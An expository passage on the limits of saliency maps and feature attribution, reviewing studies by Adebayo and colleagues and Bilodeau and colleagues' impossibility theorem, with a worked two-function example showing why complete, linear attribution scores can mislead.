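People mostly want maps to find out what is wrong with a network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested that use directly by planting several kinds of fault. The maps revealed when a network relied on the background instead of the object, but they did not reliably expose training images with wrong labels. Methods with a modified backward rule also failed to show that the upper layers had been re-randomised, as expected from the sanity checks. When people had to judge whether a model was defective, they relied mainly on its predictions and got little from the maps.

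A background shortcut is easy to test for if the user already suspects it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on a planted signal and tested whether someone unaware of it would discover it. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for signals such as a blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to mark. The maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it did not.

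That second error could do more harm in practice, because a team may spend weeks removing a shortcut that its network never used. In the successful cases, such as the spoon in the chocolate-sauce photograph and the coded patch in the corner of the digits, the researchers formed a suspicion from the map and then changed the image to check it.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for caution about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. They proved that for a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can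 do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input.

One input is enough to see the idea. Take the baseline 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that.

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But lowering x to 0.9 lowers f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.2, and a user can't tell from the score which will happen. If the method is also linear, the same problem extends to many inputs, because the function can bend along each one in a way the score doesn't show.

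The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM, because their scores don't in general add up to a change in the output. Its conditions are therefore too narrow to support Sarpong and Commey's reading that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. The gradient separates the two models here, since it is 1 for f and −2 for g, but it could mispredict the effect of the step to 0.9 if there were another bend at 0.95.

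The theorem also concerns only what can happen for some model in a rich class. It leaves open whether training tends to produce networks on which complete methods do well, and only experiments can settle that. It also doesn't limit what can be learned by running the network. Someone who wants to know what happens at x = 0.9 can run the model at 0.9, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a user has stated the question precisely, repeated runs can outperform elaborate attribution methods.
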